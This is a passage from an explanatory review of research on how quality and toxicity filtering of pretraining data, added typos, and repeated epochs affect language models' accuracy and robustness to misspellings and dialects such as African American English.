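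The table shows F1 scores for slot labelling, which combine the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. In the test requests, 15% of the words were misspelled, with misspellings taken from lists of people's real errors.

| When the model trained on misspellings | Flight requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 86.5 | 91.2 |
| Continued pretraining | 86.8 | 91.9 |
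| Fine-tuning | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Both | 94.5 | 95.1 |

Adding noise at fine-tuning raised scores by 6.1 points on average. Sengupta and colleagues report an average gain of 0.3 points from noisy pretraining, although their figures for the two datasets average 0.5. Adding noise at both stages was no better than adding it at fine-tuning alone.

The comparison isn't quite fair to noisy pretraining. The misspelling rate was four times as high in fine-tuning, and the model with noisy pretraining was then fine-tuned on clean requests, which may have undone some of the benefit. Fine-tuning with noise also directly teaches the skills the test requires, such as recognizing a misspelled city name as a city. The experiment shows that noise added during fine-tuning can work very well even in a model that learned from edited text, but a whole pretraining run on messy text might help more than the 9,500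 extra steps did.

Today's language models usually answer questions without being fine-tuned for each task, so their developers would need a remedy that works across tasks. Kojima and colleagues developed one for models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took web text, added typos to roughly half of the documents, and continued pretraining the models on about 64 million tokens of it, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining.

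If a model simply learns to predict the next token of misspelled text, it also learns to produce misspellings. The researchers avoided this by leaving the damaged words out of the training target. For each intact word, they trained the model to make the same prediction after damaged text as the original model makes after clean text. The loss for one such word is

loss = −Σ P_original(v | clean text so far) × ln P_new(v | damaged text so far),

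where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. Suppose the original model reads "She peeled an apple and" and gives "ate" a probability of 30%. Training then pushes the new model to give "ate" 30% after "She peeled an applle and".

Kojima and colleagues tested five models on four classification tasks, replacing many of the words with real misspellings. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 20 comparisons. For example, Llama3-8B's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic rose from 77.6% to 80.7% on misspelled stories and from 83.3% to 83.8% on clean ones. The method also helped with damage that the models hadn't trained on. On a mixture of split words, stray capitals and masked letters, accuracy rose in nine of ten comparisons and stayed the same in the tenth.

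After ordinary next-token training on the misspelled text, Llama3-8B's accuracy on misspelled news fell to 8.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had evidently stopped answering properly. Ordinary training on clean text also lowered accuracy, to 71.8%. Kojima and colleagues attribute this to the small batches of text in each training step. GPT2-XL did about equally badly after ordinary training on clean and on misspelled text. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of typos in a normal pretraining run.

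The gains tended to shrink as the models got larger, partly because larger models lost less accuracy to typos to begin with. Kojima and colleagues suggest that large models have already learned which misspelling goes with which word from the typos in their web text. If so, strict filtering could make them less robust to typos. But larger models may also just be better at using context, and Zhao's team found that size didn't consistently protect against typos. None of these experiments pretrained large models on the same web documents with and without their spelling errors, which would be needed to decide between these explanations.

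### Noise as practice for dialects

A dialect's spellings can break words into unfamiliar tokens much as typos do. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) tested whether noise in standard text prepares a model for dialects that were rare in its training data. They continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text, either clean or with one of four kinds of noise added. They then used standard-language text to train simple classifiers on the model's embeddings, its internal representations of each text. They tested these classifiers on varieties such as Bavarian and Neapolitan.

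These are the average gains over the original model on nine tasks:

| Text used for continued pretraining | Average gain on dialects |
|---|---|
| Clean | 2.8 points |
| Correct spelling, unusual splits into tokens | 2.2 |
| Some tokens replaced at random | 2.8 |
| Letter changes that imitate the sounds of dialects | 2.7 |
| Random letter changes | 4.3 |

Training on text with random letter changes produced the largest average gain, 4.3 points, but training on clean text produced about two thirds of that, so the noise itself added only 1.5 points. The results varied considerably between tests. In recognizing what Swiss German speakers were requesting, the original model scored 53.0%, the one trained on clean text 51.9% and the one trained with random letter changes 60.0%. In recognizing names in Arabic dialects, the model trained on clean text scored higher than the one trained with letter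 changes, 54.0 to 52.7.

Clean and noisy text also seem to improve performance on dialects in different ways. Srivastava and Chiang measured how well each model predicted ordinary text, and how similar its representations were for the same sentence in standard language and in dialect. With random letter changes, the gains on dialects correlated with more similar representations (0.81) but not with better prediction (0.01). With clean text, the gains correlated weakly with better prediction (0.38). Clean text apparently improves the model's general language ability, while noise trains it to treat different spellings as the same word. These are correlations, so they don't prove that either change caused the gains.

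Random noise did much worse in *DialUp! Modeling the Language Continuum* by Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025), which aimed to translate 49 dialects and smaller languages into English with the help of a related major language, such as Italian for Sicilian. The team altered 100,000 sentences in each major language, using rules that consistently changed sounds, word endings and function words such as "the" and "of" to imitate how related languages differ, and then fine-tuned two translation models on the results.

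The rules raised scores for the varieties that the models had translated poorly by an average of 4.1 BLEU points with one model and 3.2 with the other. Random changes to letters and words raised them by 0.4 and 0.1, no more than fine-tuning on unaltered sentences did. The rules helped Romance varieties most, by up to 11.5 points, and Arabic varieties only a little. Scores for varieties that the models already translated well rose little or fell.

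The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Bafna's random noise also replaced whole words, which destroys meaning. Srivastava and Chiang borrowed only DialUp's sound rules, not its rules for endings and function words. The tasks also differed. A classifier can recognize a request to set an alarm from one or two words, whereas translation depends on nearly all of them. For translation, at least, it seems to matter a lot whether the errors in the training text resemble those in the input.

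### The remark about phi-1

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) blamed narrow training data for their own model's poor handling of errors. Their paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need*, introduced phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes code. They trained it on about 6 billion tokens of web data selected for "textbook quality" and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, a high score for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

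*Textbooks Are All You Need* says in its conclusion that phi-1's performance "substantially degrades when there are grammatical mistakes in the prompt", and attributes this to the structured nature of the training data and its lack of diversity in language and style. This explanation is close to the argument against filtering, even though phi-1's developers had good reason to defend their data.

Still, the remark gives no figure for the loss and no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary web data. Phi-1 was also sensitive to prompt changes unrelated to grammar. According to an appendix to *Textbooks Are All You Need*, it failed when a prompt asked for a network with four layers instead of three, and adding a line that loaded a software library could make it succeed at a task it had just failed. A model this small, trained on so little text and specialized in code,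 might have struggled with bad grammar however its developers had chosen the data.

The report on its successor, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), gives an example of a different kind of robustness. Early versions of phi-1.5 ignored an unexpected mention of rain in July and continued the story with basketball in the park, but the finished model kept the rain in the story. This shows progress in following an odd premise, not in coping with faulty grammar. The similar suspicion about Phi-3.5-mini in the LANTERN paper is also untested.

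### Whether added noise can replace what a filter removed

A developer could filter strictly and then add typos in a short final stage of training. This looks like a good plan, given the results from Sengupta's and Kojima's teams. Added typos have an advantage over natural ones because the developer knows the correct word behind each typo and can train the model to treat the typo like that word. Natural typos come without corrections, and often on pages that the developer would rather not train on.

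The usual reply is that added noise protects only against errors that somebody thought to simulate. Sengupta and colleagues tested this by training BERT on one kind of noise and testing it on others. These are slot-labelling scores on the flight requests:

| Noise added at fine-tuning | Misspelled requests | Abbreviated requests | Requests in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 78.0 | 22.7 |
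| Misspellings | 94.6 | 87.8 | 50.1 |
| Abbreviations | 90.0 | 90.8 | 36.2 |
| Capitals | 88.4 | 81.1 | 94.9 |

The reply is partly right. Training on misspellings gave most of the available protection against abbreviations, but a model that hadn't trained on capitals still did very badly with them. Training on misspellings didn't help at all with slot labelling in paraphrased requests.

Other writing systems produce errors that developers working in English might overlook. A Korean typist combines letters into syllable blocks, so one wrong letter can produce a different but valid block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that running a general Korean corrector first, or warning the model about possible typos, gave little or no reliable improvement. Having the model reason before it answered helped on questions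 both with and without typos. GPT-5.4, by contrast, lost more accuracy to English typos when it reasoned at length.

*BERTwich* (2023) argues that fine-tuning adapts a model to a task but doesn't seem to change it thoroughly enough to handle non-standard language. The paper's method adds layers before and after BERT's own and trains them on noisy text. Combined with noise during fine-tuning, this improved the handling of dialects.

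The harm a filter does may depend on whether the text it removed contained unfamiliar spellings or unfamiliar words. *We're Calling an Intervention* (2024) found that more data was vital for adapting models to new vocabulary but had limited benefits when only the letters within words varied. Developers can generate misspellings of "definitely" with a few lines of code, or copy them from a list, but they can't do the same for slang and dialect words they don't know. Karpukhin's typos did not help with the vocabulary of Reddit. A filter that discards informal writing is therefore likely to do more lasting harm to a model's vocabulary than to its tolerance of typos.

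## What happens when a quality filter is made stricter

A few teams have measured the effect of a quality filter directly by training several models on text from the same crawl and varying how much the filter discards, mostly with models of about a billion parameters. Moderate filtering usually raised accuracy, while very strict filtering often added little or undid some of the gain. Nearly all the tests used clean, standard English, so they are only indirect evidence about robustness. They can show that a filter has made a model worse at some subject or genre, but not whether the model stays accurate on text with typing errors.

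### Gao's experiment

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested the filtering rule OpenAI used for GPT-3. The rule becomes stricter as its parameter alpha rises. At six settings of alpha between 1 and 8, it discarded 41%, 64%, 76%, 83%, 88% and 93% of the documents. GPT-3's own filter discarded about 98.7% of the data.

A stricter filter normally leaves a smaller corpus, which could itself make a model worse. Gao avoided this by running more of the crawl through the stricter filters, until he had 40 gigabytes of text at each setting. All his models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained for the same number of steps. Apart from chance, any difference between them should come from the kind of text the filter kept.

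He tested the models on 13 tasks without any further training. The tasks included common-sense and science questions, questions about medical research (PubMedQA), and LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. On several tasks, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing or varied too much to show a trend. On most of the others, accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. The turning point differed from task to task, and the fall was especially sudden on PubMedQA. On almost every task, at least one looser setting beat the strictest one.

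The comparison is well designed but small. Gao's margins of error account for the limited number of test questions but not for random variation between training runs. His result is consistent with the claim by Brown and colleagues that filtering helped GPT-3, because a very strict filter can be better than no filter and still be worse than a looser one.

### Why stricter selection can backfire

Gao suggests that accuracy fell because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Here the measure is how closely a page resembles the reference corpus. This resemblance correlates fairly well with quality among ordinary web pages, but many of the highest-scoring pages may score well because they look like the corpus on the surface.

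Suppose a crawl of 1,000 pages contains 100 good news articles, 100 good pages of medicine and fiction, 20 advertisements written to look like news, and 780 pages of boilerplate. The reference corpus is mostly news, so the news articles and disguised advertisements get high scores, the medicine and fiction get middling scores, and the boilerplate gets low scores. Removing the low-scoring pages raises the share of good pages from 20% to 91%. Removing the middling pages as well lowers it to 83% and leaves no medicine or fiction.

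Gao tested whether real filtering removes whole kinds of text in this way. He trained a classifier to distinguish between a collection of books and OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages in GPT-3's reference corpus, and ran it on each of his filtered datasets. The share of book-like text stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, and then fell sharply. If the filter selected for quality in general, the share should have risen, because junk pages look nothing like books. When he repeated the test with medical abstracts, the share of similar text began to fall at a looser filter setting.

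This supports the premise that filtering narrows data diversity, but the link to accuracy is less certain. As the filter discarded more documents, book-like text began to decline about 20 percentage points before accuracy on LAMBADA did. Gao can only suggest that the books and the LAMBADA passages differ too much for the two curves to match. His classifier also had to label every page as either book-like or OpenWebText-like, so a filter built to find pages like those in OpenWebText was bound to reduce the measured amount of book-like text to some extent.

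The point at which a stricter filter stops helping varies a great deal. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), benchmark scores for French models rose until the filter discarded 90% of the text, and were about 1% lower when it discarded 95%. On one of the two corpora, the filter had to discard about half of the text before the model did better than one trained on the unfiltered corpus. German models in *Repetition over Diversity* also did best on small, strictly selected subsets. Gao didn't expect his thresholds to carry over to other classifiers, datasets or tasks.

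### Quality filters and toxicity filters

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* is broader than Gao's paper. It compares 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, that differ in the age, sources or filtering of their training data. The researchers filtered C4 with the quality classifier used for two Google models, PaLM and GLaM, and with Perspective, a toxicity classifier that estimates how likely people are to find a text rude, insulting or profane. They then fine-tuned every model to answer questions and tested it on datasets from several fields.

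The table shows the change in accuracy, in per cent, compared with a model trained on all of C4. The last column is for contrast sets, which are test questions edited slightly so that the right answer changes.

| Text removed | Share of C4 kept | Average | Biomedical | Books | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5 | +6.1 | −2.2 | +6.1 |
| Lowest quality | 84% | +1.0 | +3.7 | −4.0 | +4.9 |
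| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2 | +1.8 | −3.5 | +6.8 |
| Lowest quality | 46% | +0.7 | +1.7 | −6.7 | +4.2 |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −6.4 |
| Most toxic | 86% | −1.2 | −2.9 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0 | −3.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Most toxic | 61% | −2.7 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −3.5 |

Every quality filter raised the average despite removing training text. The mildest one raised it most, which roughly fits Gao's finding, although here the stricter filters also left less text. The exception was questions about books, where accuracy fell by 6.7% under the strictest filter, even though the classifier had been trained to favour text like that in books and Wikipedia.

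Of these tests, the contrast sets come closest to measuring robustness, and the quality filters raised accuracy on them by 4.2% to 6.8%. This is encouraging for filtering, but it may be weak evidence about typos. Contrast sets test whether a model notices a small change that matters, such as "before" instead of "after", whereas handling a typo requires ignoring a small change that doesn't matter.

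Toxicity filters had the opposite effect on most questions. Removing the most toxic 24% of C4 lowered average accuracy by 2.0%, while removing the 27% with the lowest quality scores raised it by 1.2%, so the loss of text can't fully explain the drop. One likely reason is that toxic documents in these corpora had higher quality scores, on average, than other documents. Books, for example, contain a lot of well-edited prose and a lot of swearing and sex.

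Toxicity filtering also made models worse at recognizing toxic text. The models that did best at this task had trained on data with the *least* toxic documents removed. This resembles the result for image models trained without sketches and paintings. Even fine-tuning the language models on examples of the task didn't fully make up for the missing toxic text.

These experiments were too expensive to repeat, so each figure comes from a single training run, and differences of one or two per cent could be chance. Some of the results also conflict with *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the corpus of that name. Its developers trained 1.2-billion-parameter models to compare two thresholds for removing hateful and sexual text. The stricter threshold removed about 30% of the text and generally gave better benchmark scores than the looser one, which removed 5.5% to 7.3%. However, they used different classifiers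 and removed single sentences rather than whole documents, which may do less damage.

The *Dolma* experiments also tested C4's punctuation rule, which can remove carelessly typed text as well as menus. Applied to whole paragraphs, it removed 22.7% of the characters. On its own, it improved both benchmark scores and text prediction more than the full set of C4 or Gopher rules did. But the benchmarks consist of properly punctuated text, so the gain doesn't show how the model would handle questions written without full stops.

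### What a quality classifier selects

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that it is partly wrong to describe a quality classifier as a way to find web text that resembles a small, trusted reference set, as developers often do. They filtered a crawl in the usual way, using a simple classifier on embeddings, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring share. At every setting, they had enough text to avoid repeating any of it.

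As the filter kept a smaller share of the crawl, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, generally rose, though it dipped at the strictest settings when the reference set was mathematical web pages. For most reference sets, the models got better at predicting the reference set only up to a point and then got worse. With two of them, the most strictly filtered models were worse at predicting the reference set than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference set, these predictions should have improved as the filter became stricter.

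The reason lies in what the classifier's score measures. For an ideal classifier, the score of a document x is

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x)),

where p_ref(x) is how probable such a document is in the reference set and p_crawl(x) how probable it is in the crawl. A high score therefore requires a document to be typical of the reference set and also rare in the crawl. Suppose that recipes make up 4% of the reference set and 2% of the crawl, while physics explanations make up 1% and 0.1%. Recipes then score 4/6, or 0.67, and physics explanations score 1/1.1, or 0.91. A strict filter keeps the physics and drops the recipes, although recipes are four times as common in the reference set.

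Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by scoring a reference set with its own classifier and dividing it into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom-scoring tenth. The top-scoring tenths also had embeddings closer to those of the ARC-Easy questions. Benchmark scores can rise while prediction of the reference set gets worse because the filter moves the training text towards the part of the reference set that most resembles exam questions.

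A model trained on the selected data can even outperform one trained on the reference set. The researchers built a large reference set from the 20% of the crawl that scored highest against a small reference set. They then used the large set to train a second classifier and kept only the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the large reference set.

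The finding weakens the case for filtering, because part of the gain on benchmarks may come from training text that more closely matches the test questions rather than from greater general ability. It also weakens the simplest version of the case against filtering, in which a strict filter leaves only text in Wikipedia's style. What a filter leaves may depend on accidental features of the reference texts, such as their length. One reference set consisted of short texts, and the classifier trained on it gave short documents higher scores.

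### Whether cleaner training text helps with messier text

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested filtered models on text of lower quality than they had trained on, which is closer to the question of robustness. They call one dataset better conditioned than another if it satisfies

L(model trained on clean text, messy text) ≤ L(model trained on messy text, messy text).

Here L is the loss on the text named second. Because real training is imperfect, a model trained on clean text may predict messy text better than a model trained on the messy text itself. It may learn the language faster from clean examples and then apply what it has learned to messy ones. This would be impossible with perfect training and unlimited data.

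In one experiment, the researchers trained models on mixtures with different shares of documents whose tokens had been shuffled. Models trained on fewer shuffled documents mostly did better, even on test mixtures with more of them. The exception was the model trained on no shuffled documents. This fits the experiments with added typos, in which a little exposure helped a lot. But the parallel is loose, because shuffling destroys a document's meaning and most typos don't.

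Nait Saada and colleagues found no such pattern when they replaced shuffling with quality scores. They divided the crawl into bands by score and trained a model on each. Models trained on the middle bands predicted the bottom 30% of the crawl better than models trained on that 30%, and the top 5% better than models trained on that 5%. They suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

This is some of the best evidence on how strict a filter should be. Discarding the bottom 30% seems to do little harm, even if the model later has to handle similar text, while training on only the top 5% is a poor choice even for predicting high-scoring text. This supports the researchers' advice to use filters to remove bad text on a large scale, not to pick out a tiny "golden" subset. Most of their ARC-Easy scores kept rising as the filter became stricter, so those scores alone would not have led to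 that advice. However, a document that the filter scores low isn't necessarily full of misspellings, and these results are about how well small models predict text.

### Keeping variety on purpose

A developer can also select for variety directly. D4, a method that Tirumala and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes documents whose embeddings lie close together, so that common kinds of page take up less of the corpus. The *Dolma* paper cites it among the evidence that deduplication helps models learn more from each token, which concerns efficiency rather than robustness. Leverage score sampling, a more recent method, did better than quality filtering on program code.

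Choosing varied sources is the simpler approach, and there is more evidence for it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* removed one source at a time from The Pile and measured the effect on question answering. Removing books, 7% of the text, lowered average accuracy by 2.7%. Removing academic papers, 13% of the text, made almost no difference. Removing the Common Crawl portion lowered average accuracy by 4.8%, and it hurt accuracy on academic questions more than removing the academic papers did. The researchers conclude that books and web pages help because they cover so many subjects, although the quality of the books may matter too.

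Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, looked at many more kinds of text. They trained six models with a billion parameters, each on a different corpus and with the same training settings, and tested how well they predicted text from 546 domains. These included 100 Reddit forums and 100 programming languages. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 14 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. In some domains, models trained only on Common Crawl didn't improve consistently as they trained on more text. In a similar comparison by Dolma's developers, models trained only on web pages had worse average perplexity than models trained on The Pile and other corpora with several sources.

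The web-only corpora, including C4, were all filtered, but so were the web pages in Dolma. The difference therefore seems to come from the added sources. Deas and colleagues likewise think that sources matter more than filters for how much African American English a corpus contains.

Perplexity can also reflect details that have little to do with subject or style. Magnusson and colleagues found that one model had a perplexity of 14 on academic papers from one collection and 391,171 on those from another. The collections overlap in subject, but their creators processed the text differently. Unfamiliar formatting can evidently raise perplexity far more than an unfamiliar topic does.

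### Filtered models and African American English

There seems to be no published experiment that trained models with looser and stricter quality filters and compared them on misspelled questions. The closest is a DeepMind study of toxicity filters and dialect, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, either in full or after removing documents whose Perspective toxicity score was above one of three thresholds. The strictest threshold was 0.05, which removes many documents that nobody would call toxic.

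The table gives the loss on three kinds of text; lower is better. The last row is for a smaller model trained on all of C4.

| Parameters | Share of C4 kept | Least toxic web text | Most toxic web text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 1.4 billion | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 1.4 billion | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 1.4 billion | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
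| 417 million | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

Filtering made the models worse at predicting every kind of text, and the strictest filter also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA from 50.1% to 34.9%. The most strictly filtered model predicted Wikipedia and non-toxic web text slightly better than the smaller model did, but it predicted toxic text much worse, with a loss of 3.52 compared with 2.91. A general loss of ability therefore doesn't fully explain the decline. In the terms used for image models, the model has negative effective robustness on the kind of text that the filter removed.

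Welbl and colleagues then tested the models on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in White-aligned English. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting the African American English tweets, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77. Filtering raised the loss on both groups, but more on African American English, which widened the gap.

This is the best direct evidence that a filter can make a model less robust to a dialect, but part of the effect may come from swearing. Perspective gave a toxicity score above 0.5 to 27.9% of the tweets in African American English and 15.4% of the others. A model trained on little profanity will be bad at predicting tweets that contain it, whatever their grammar. Here too, a comparison with the smaller model would show how much of the wider gap a general loss of ability could explain.

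Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, dealt better with the problem of swearing. They used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English, so they could test models on pairs that Perspective didn't rate as toxic. They made GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, less toxic after pretraining rather than filtering the pretraining corpus. One method trained it further on comments that people had labelled as non-toxic, and others steered its choice of words as it generated text.

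The methods that changed the model's predictions raised perplexity on both versions of the tweets, but disproportionately on those in African American English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With one steering method at its strongest setting, the ratio rose to nearly 400. That extreme figure reflects crude steering more than filtering. But people who read the models' continuations of half-finished tweets also found that the altered models strayed from the topic more often when the tweet was in African American English.

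Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments. Many labellers don't know the dialect and mistake it for rudeness, so a model that learns to avoid "toxic" text also learns to avoid the dialect. Quality filters could have a similar effect, because most of those Deas and colleagues tested gave lower average scores to documents in African American English. But Welbl's filters made models worse at everything, whereas quality filters tend to make them more capable, which might offset the loss of dialect text.

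The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Someone could repeat Gao's comparison, with the same amount of text at each setting, and add misspelled and dialect versions of the 13 tasks. Training models of several sizes at each setting would allow robustness to be separated from general ability. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) suggests that this would work for language models. It found that a model's loss on its training data predicts its loss on other text along a regular curve, and that the choice of pretraining data affects the curve more than any other factor tested. If a filter reduced robustness, models trained on the filtered text would follow a worse curve on misspelled questions. Testing several sizes would also matter because, in experiments by Mohri and colleagues, unfiltered text overtook filtered text as the models grew.

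## How model size and repeated data change the cost of filtering

Gao could train all his models on the same amount of text because he had more of the crawl to filter. A developer who already uses most of the available web has little more to filter, so a stricter filter leaves less text, and the model has to train on that text more times. Whether the filter is still worth using depends on the size of the model and how long it trains.

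### Fewer documents, more epochs

The common Chinchilla guideline recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a model with a trillion parameters would have to train on all of it about five times. Many developers train for much longer, because a small model trained this way is cheaper to run than a large one. Mohri and colleagues cite a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter for DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, even a model with 100 billion parameters would have to train on DCLM-Baseline nearly 16 times.

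A language model learns less from a text with each repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that models could be trained on the same text for about four epochs before it became much less useful than new text. At some point, then, a model learns more from a new page of mediocre text than from a good page repeated many times.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues measured when filtering stops helping CLIP models, which match pictures with captions. They started with 128 million captioned pictures from the web and applied a filter like LAION's, which keeps about 10%. When they trained on 128 million examples, so that the model saw each filtered picture ten times, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. The advantage shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million examples, or 35 passes through the filtered pictures,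 the model trained on the unfiltered collection did better.

They describe the decline with a half-life, as physicists do for radioactive material:

usefulness at viewing k + 1 = usefulness at first viewing × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of repeats after which an example is half as useful as it was at first. Suppose τ is 4 and a good picture starts with a usefulness of 1. By the fourth viewing its usefulness has fallen to 0.59, so a worse picture that starts at 0.6 is then slightly more useful. A strict filter is therefore best when there is too little computing power to reach a fourth viewing, while a looser filter works better when there is a lot. In the experiments, keeping only the top 10 to 20% worked best for the shortest training runs, and keeping more worked best for the longest.

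Goyal and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the threshold to suit their computing budget, but their numbers don't apply to text. CLIP learns by comparing each picture with other pictures' captions, so doubling the collection quadruples the possible comparisons. Developers of such models also routinely train for 30 or 40 epochs.

### When repeating filtered text pays

Training a language model repeatedly on a filtered dataset can work better than training it once on the larger corpus from which the dataset was drawn. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compares DCLM-Baseline with a larger RefinedWeb-style corpus. DCLM-Baseline contains the 10% of that corpus's documents that a quality classifier scored highest, so ten epochs on it take about as much computation as one epoch on the full corpus. The ten epochs gave better average scores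 on 22 standard tasks at several computing budgets.

The result held only after the researchers changed weight decay, a training setting that steadily pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes the text harder to memorize. The table gives average scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters. Each was trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline in total, so fewer epochs mean more distinct text.

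| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten epochs. The researchers suggest multiplying it by the square root of the number of epochs, which would roughly triple it for ten, but doubling worked better in their table. Repetition still did some harm, since training for one epoch on fresh text gave the highest score, but the harm was smaller than the gain from filtering.

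A filter can also be too strict. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compares models trained on text from different quality-score bands. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss was 2.80 for text from the top 1%, which the model had to repeat many times, and 2.33 for text from the next 9%. The paper therefore recommends loosening the filter rather than repeating a tiny selection too often.

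A filtered corpus may also contain less distinct text than its size suggests. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline consisted of near-copies, and that the share rose to 83% when they built the corpus from 20 times as much of the crawl. Documents with many copies tend to get high quality scores, so filtering increases their share. Some repetition may still be useful, because a good document may be worth training on more than once. When the team selected 138 billion training tokens from 280 billion, a model trained on a random selection that preserved the pattern of copies scored 34.1 on the 22 tasks. The score was 40.4 when they removed the copies and repeated the best remaining documents equally often, and 41.2 when they let the number of repeats rise with a document's quality score, up to five.

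German has much less web text than English, so developers of German models run short of it sooner. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik started with 496 million German web pages and used three classifiers to test whether each page was coherent, informative and educational. About 5% of the pages passed all three tests, leaving 28 billion tokens. The researchers then trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, making either 3.6 passes over these pages or one pass over a more varied set.

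| Training text | Epochs | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of pages | 1 | 34.4% |
| Random sample of coherent pages | 1 | 36.5% |
| Half random pages, then half core | 1 of random pages, 1.8 of core | 37.6% |
| Core that passed all three classifiers | 3.6 | 39.2% |
| A different strict selection, from earlier work | 4.8 | 33.1% |

The core's lead over random pages grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1 points, in models with a billion parameters. It also persisted when the smaller models trained for 7.2 epochs of the core, although the comparison model was still training on new pages. Starting with varied pages and finishing with the core was worse than using the core throughout. Repetition amplifies the effects of the filter's choices, whether they help or hurt, and the last row of the table shows that a different strict filter produced a model that did worse than one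 trained on random pages.

The German team built a separate tokenizer from each corpus. On a shared sample of ordinary German web pages, the core's tokenizer broke words into fewer pieces than the random sample's, averaging 1.40 tokens per word against 1.48. Ordinary web pages aren't a direct test of misspelled input, but the result gives no sign that filtering made the tokenizer worse at everyday text.

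Neither experiment includes an unfiltered corpus. The German "random" pages came from a corpus that already had duplicates removed and basic filters applied, and RefinedWeb's rules discard most of Common Crawl. Both experiments also hold the amount of training fixed. Fang and colleagues expect the outcome to change when text is much scarcer than computing power. In that case, they write, many epochs of DCLM-Baseline would probably do worse than a couple of epochs of the larger corpus.

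### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues studied exactly that case, and took it to the extreme by comparing filtered text with no filter at all. They asked how good a model can get from a given body of text if computing power is no object. For a dataset D, they define this as

L*(D) = the lowest loss over all model sizes M and training lengths N.

Training on all of Common Crawl in this way would take far more resources than a university has, so the researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens and ran their five filters on it. Depending on the filter, about 2% to 50% of the tokens remained. The ratio of filtered to unfiltered text was the same as in the full crawl. They then trained models with 15 million, 80 million, 330 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text for multiple epochs until improvement leveled off or they ran out of computing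 power.

Filtering was clearly better for the smallest model. After 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 epochs of the unfiltered sample, that sample still seemed unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions after enough training, and it did so sooner for larger models. The billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss, 3.37. As the compute budget grew, unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best.

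The researchers averaged the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic texts. The first two are filtered corpora, which makes the result more surprising, because a model trained on the unfiltered crawl was better at predicting the kind of text that filters are meant to select. The results on three question-answering benchmarks were much noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

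The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline's pipeline, may have done worse than no filtering only because it left about 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested 100 million tokens from that filter, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. The looser filters are still better evidence. The English filter removes only text that a language identifier rejects, and adding this text back improved the model's prediction of English. Some of it was presumably English that the identifier had missed. The rest may have taught the model something that carries over between languages, or kept it from memorizing the English text during many epochs.

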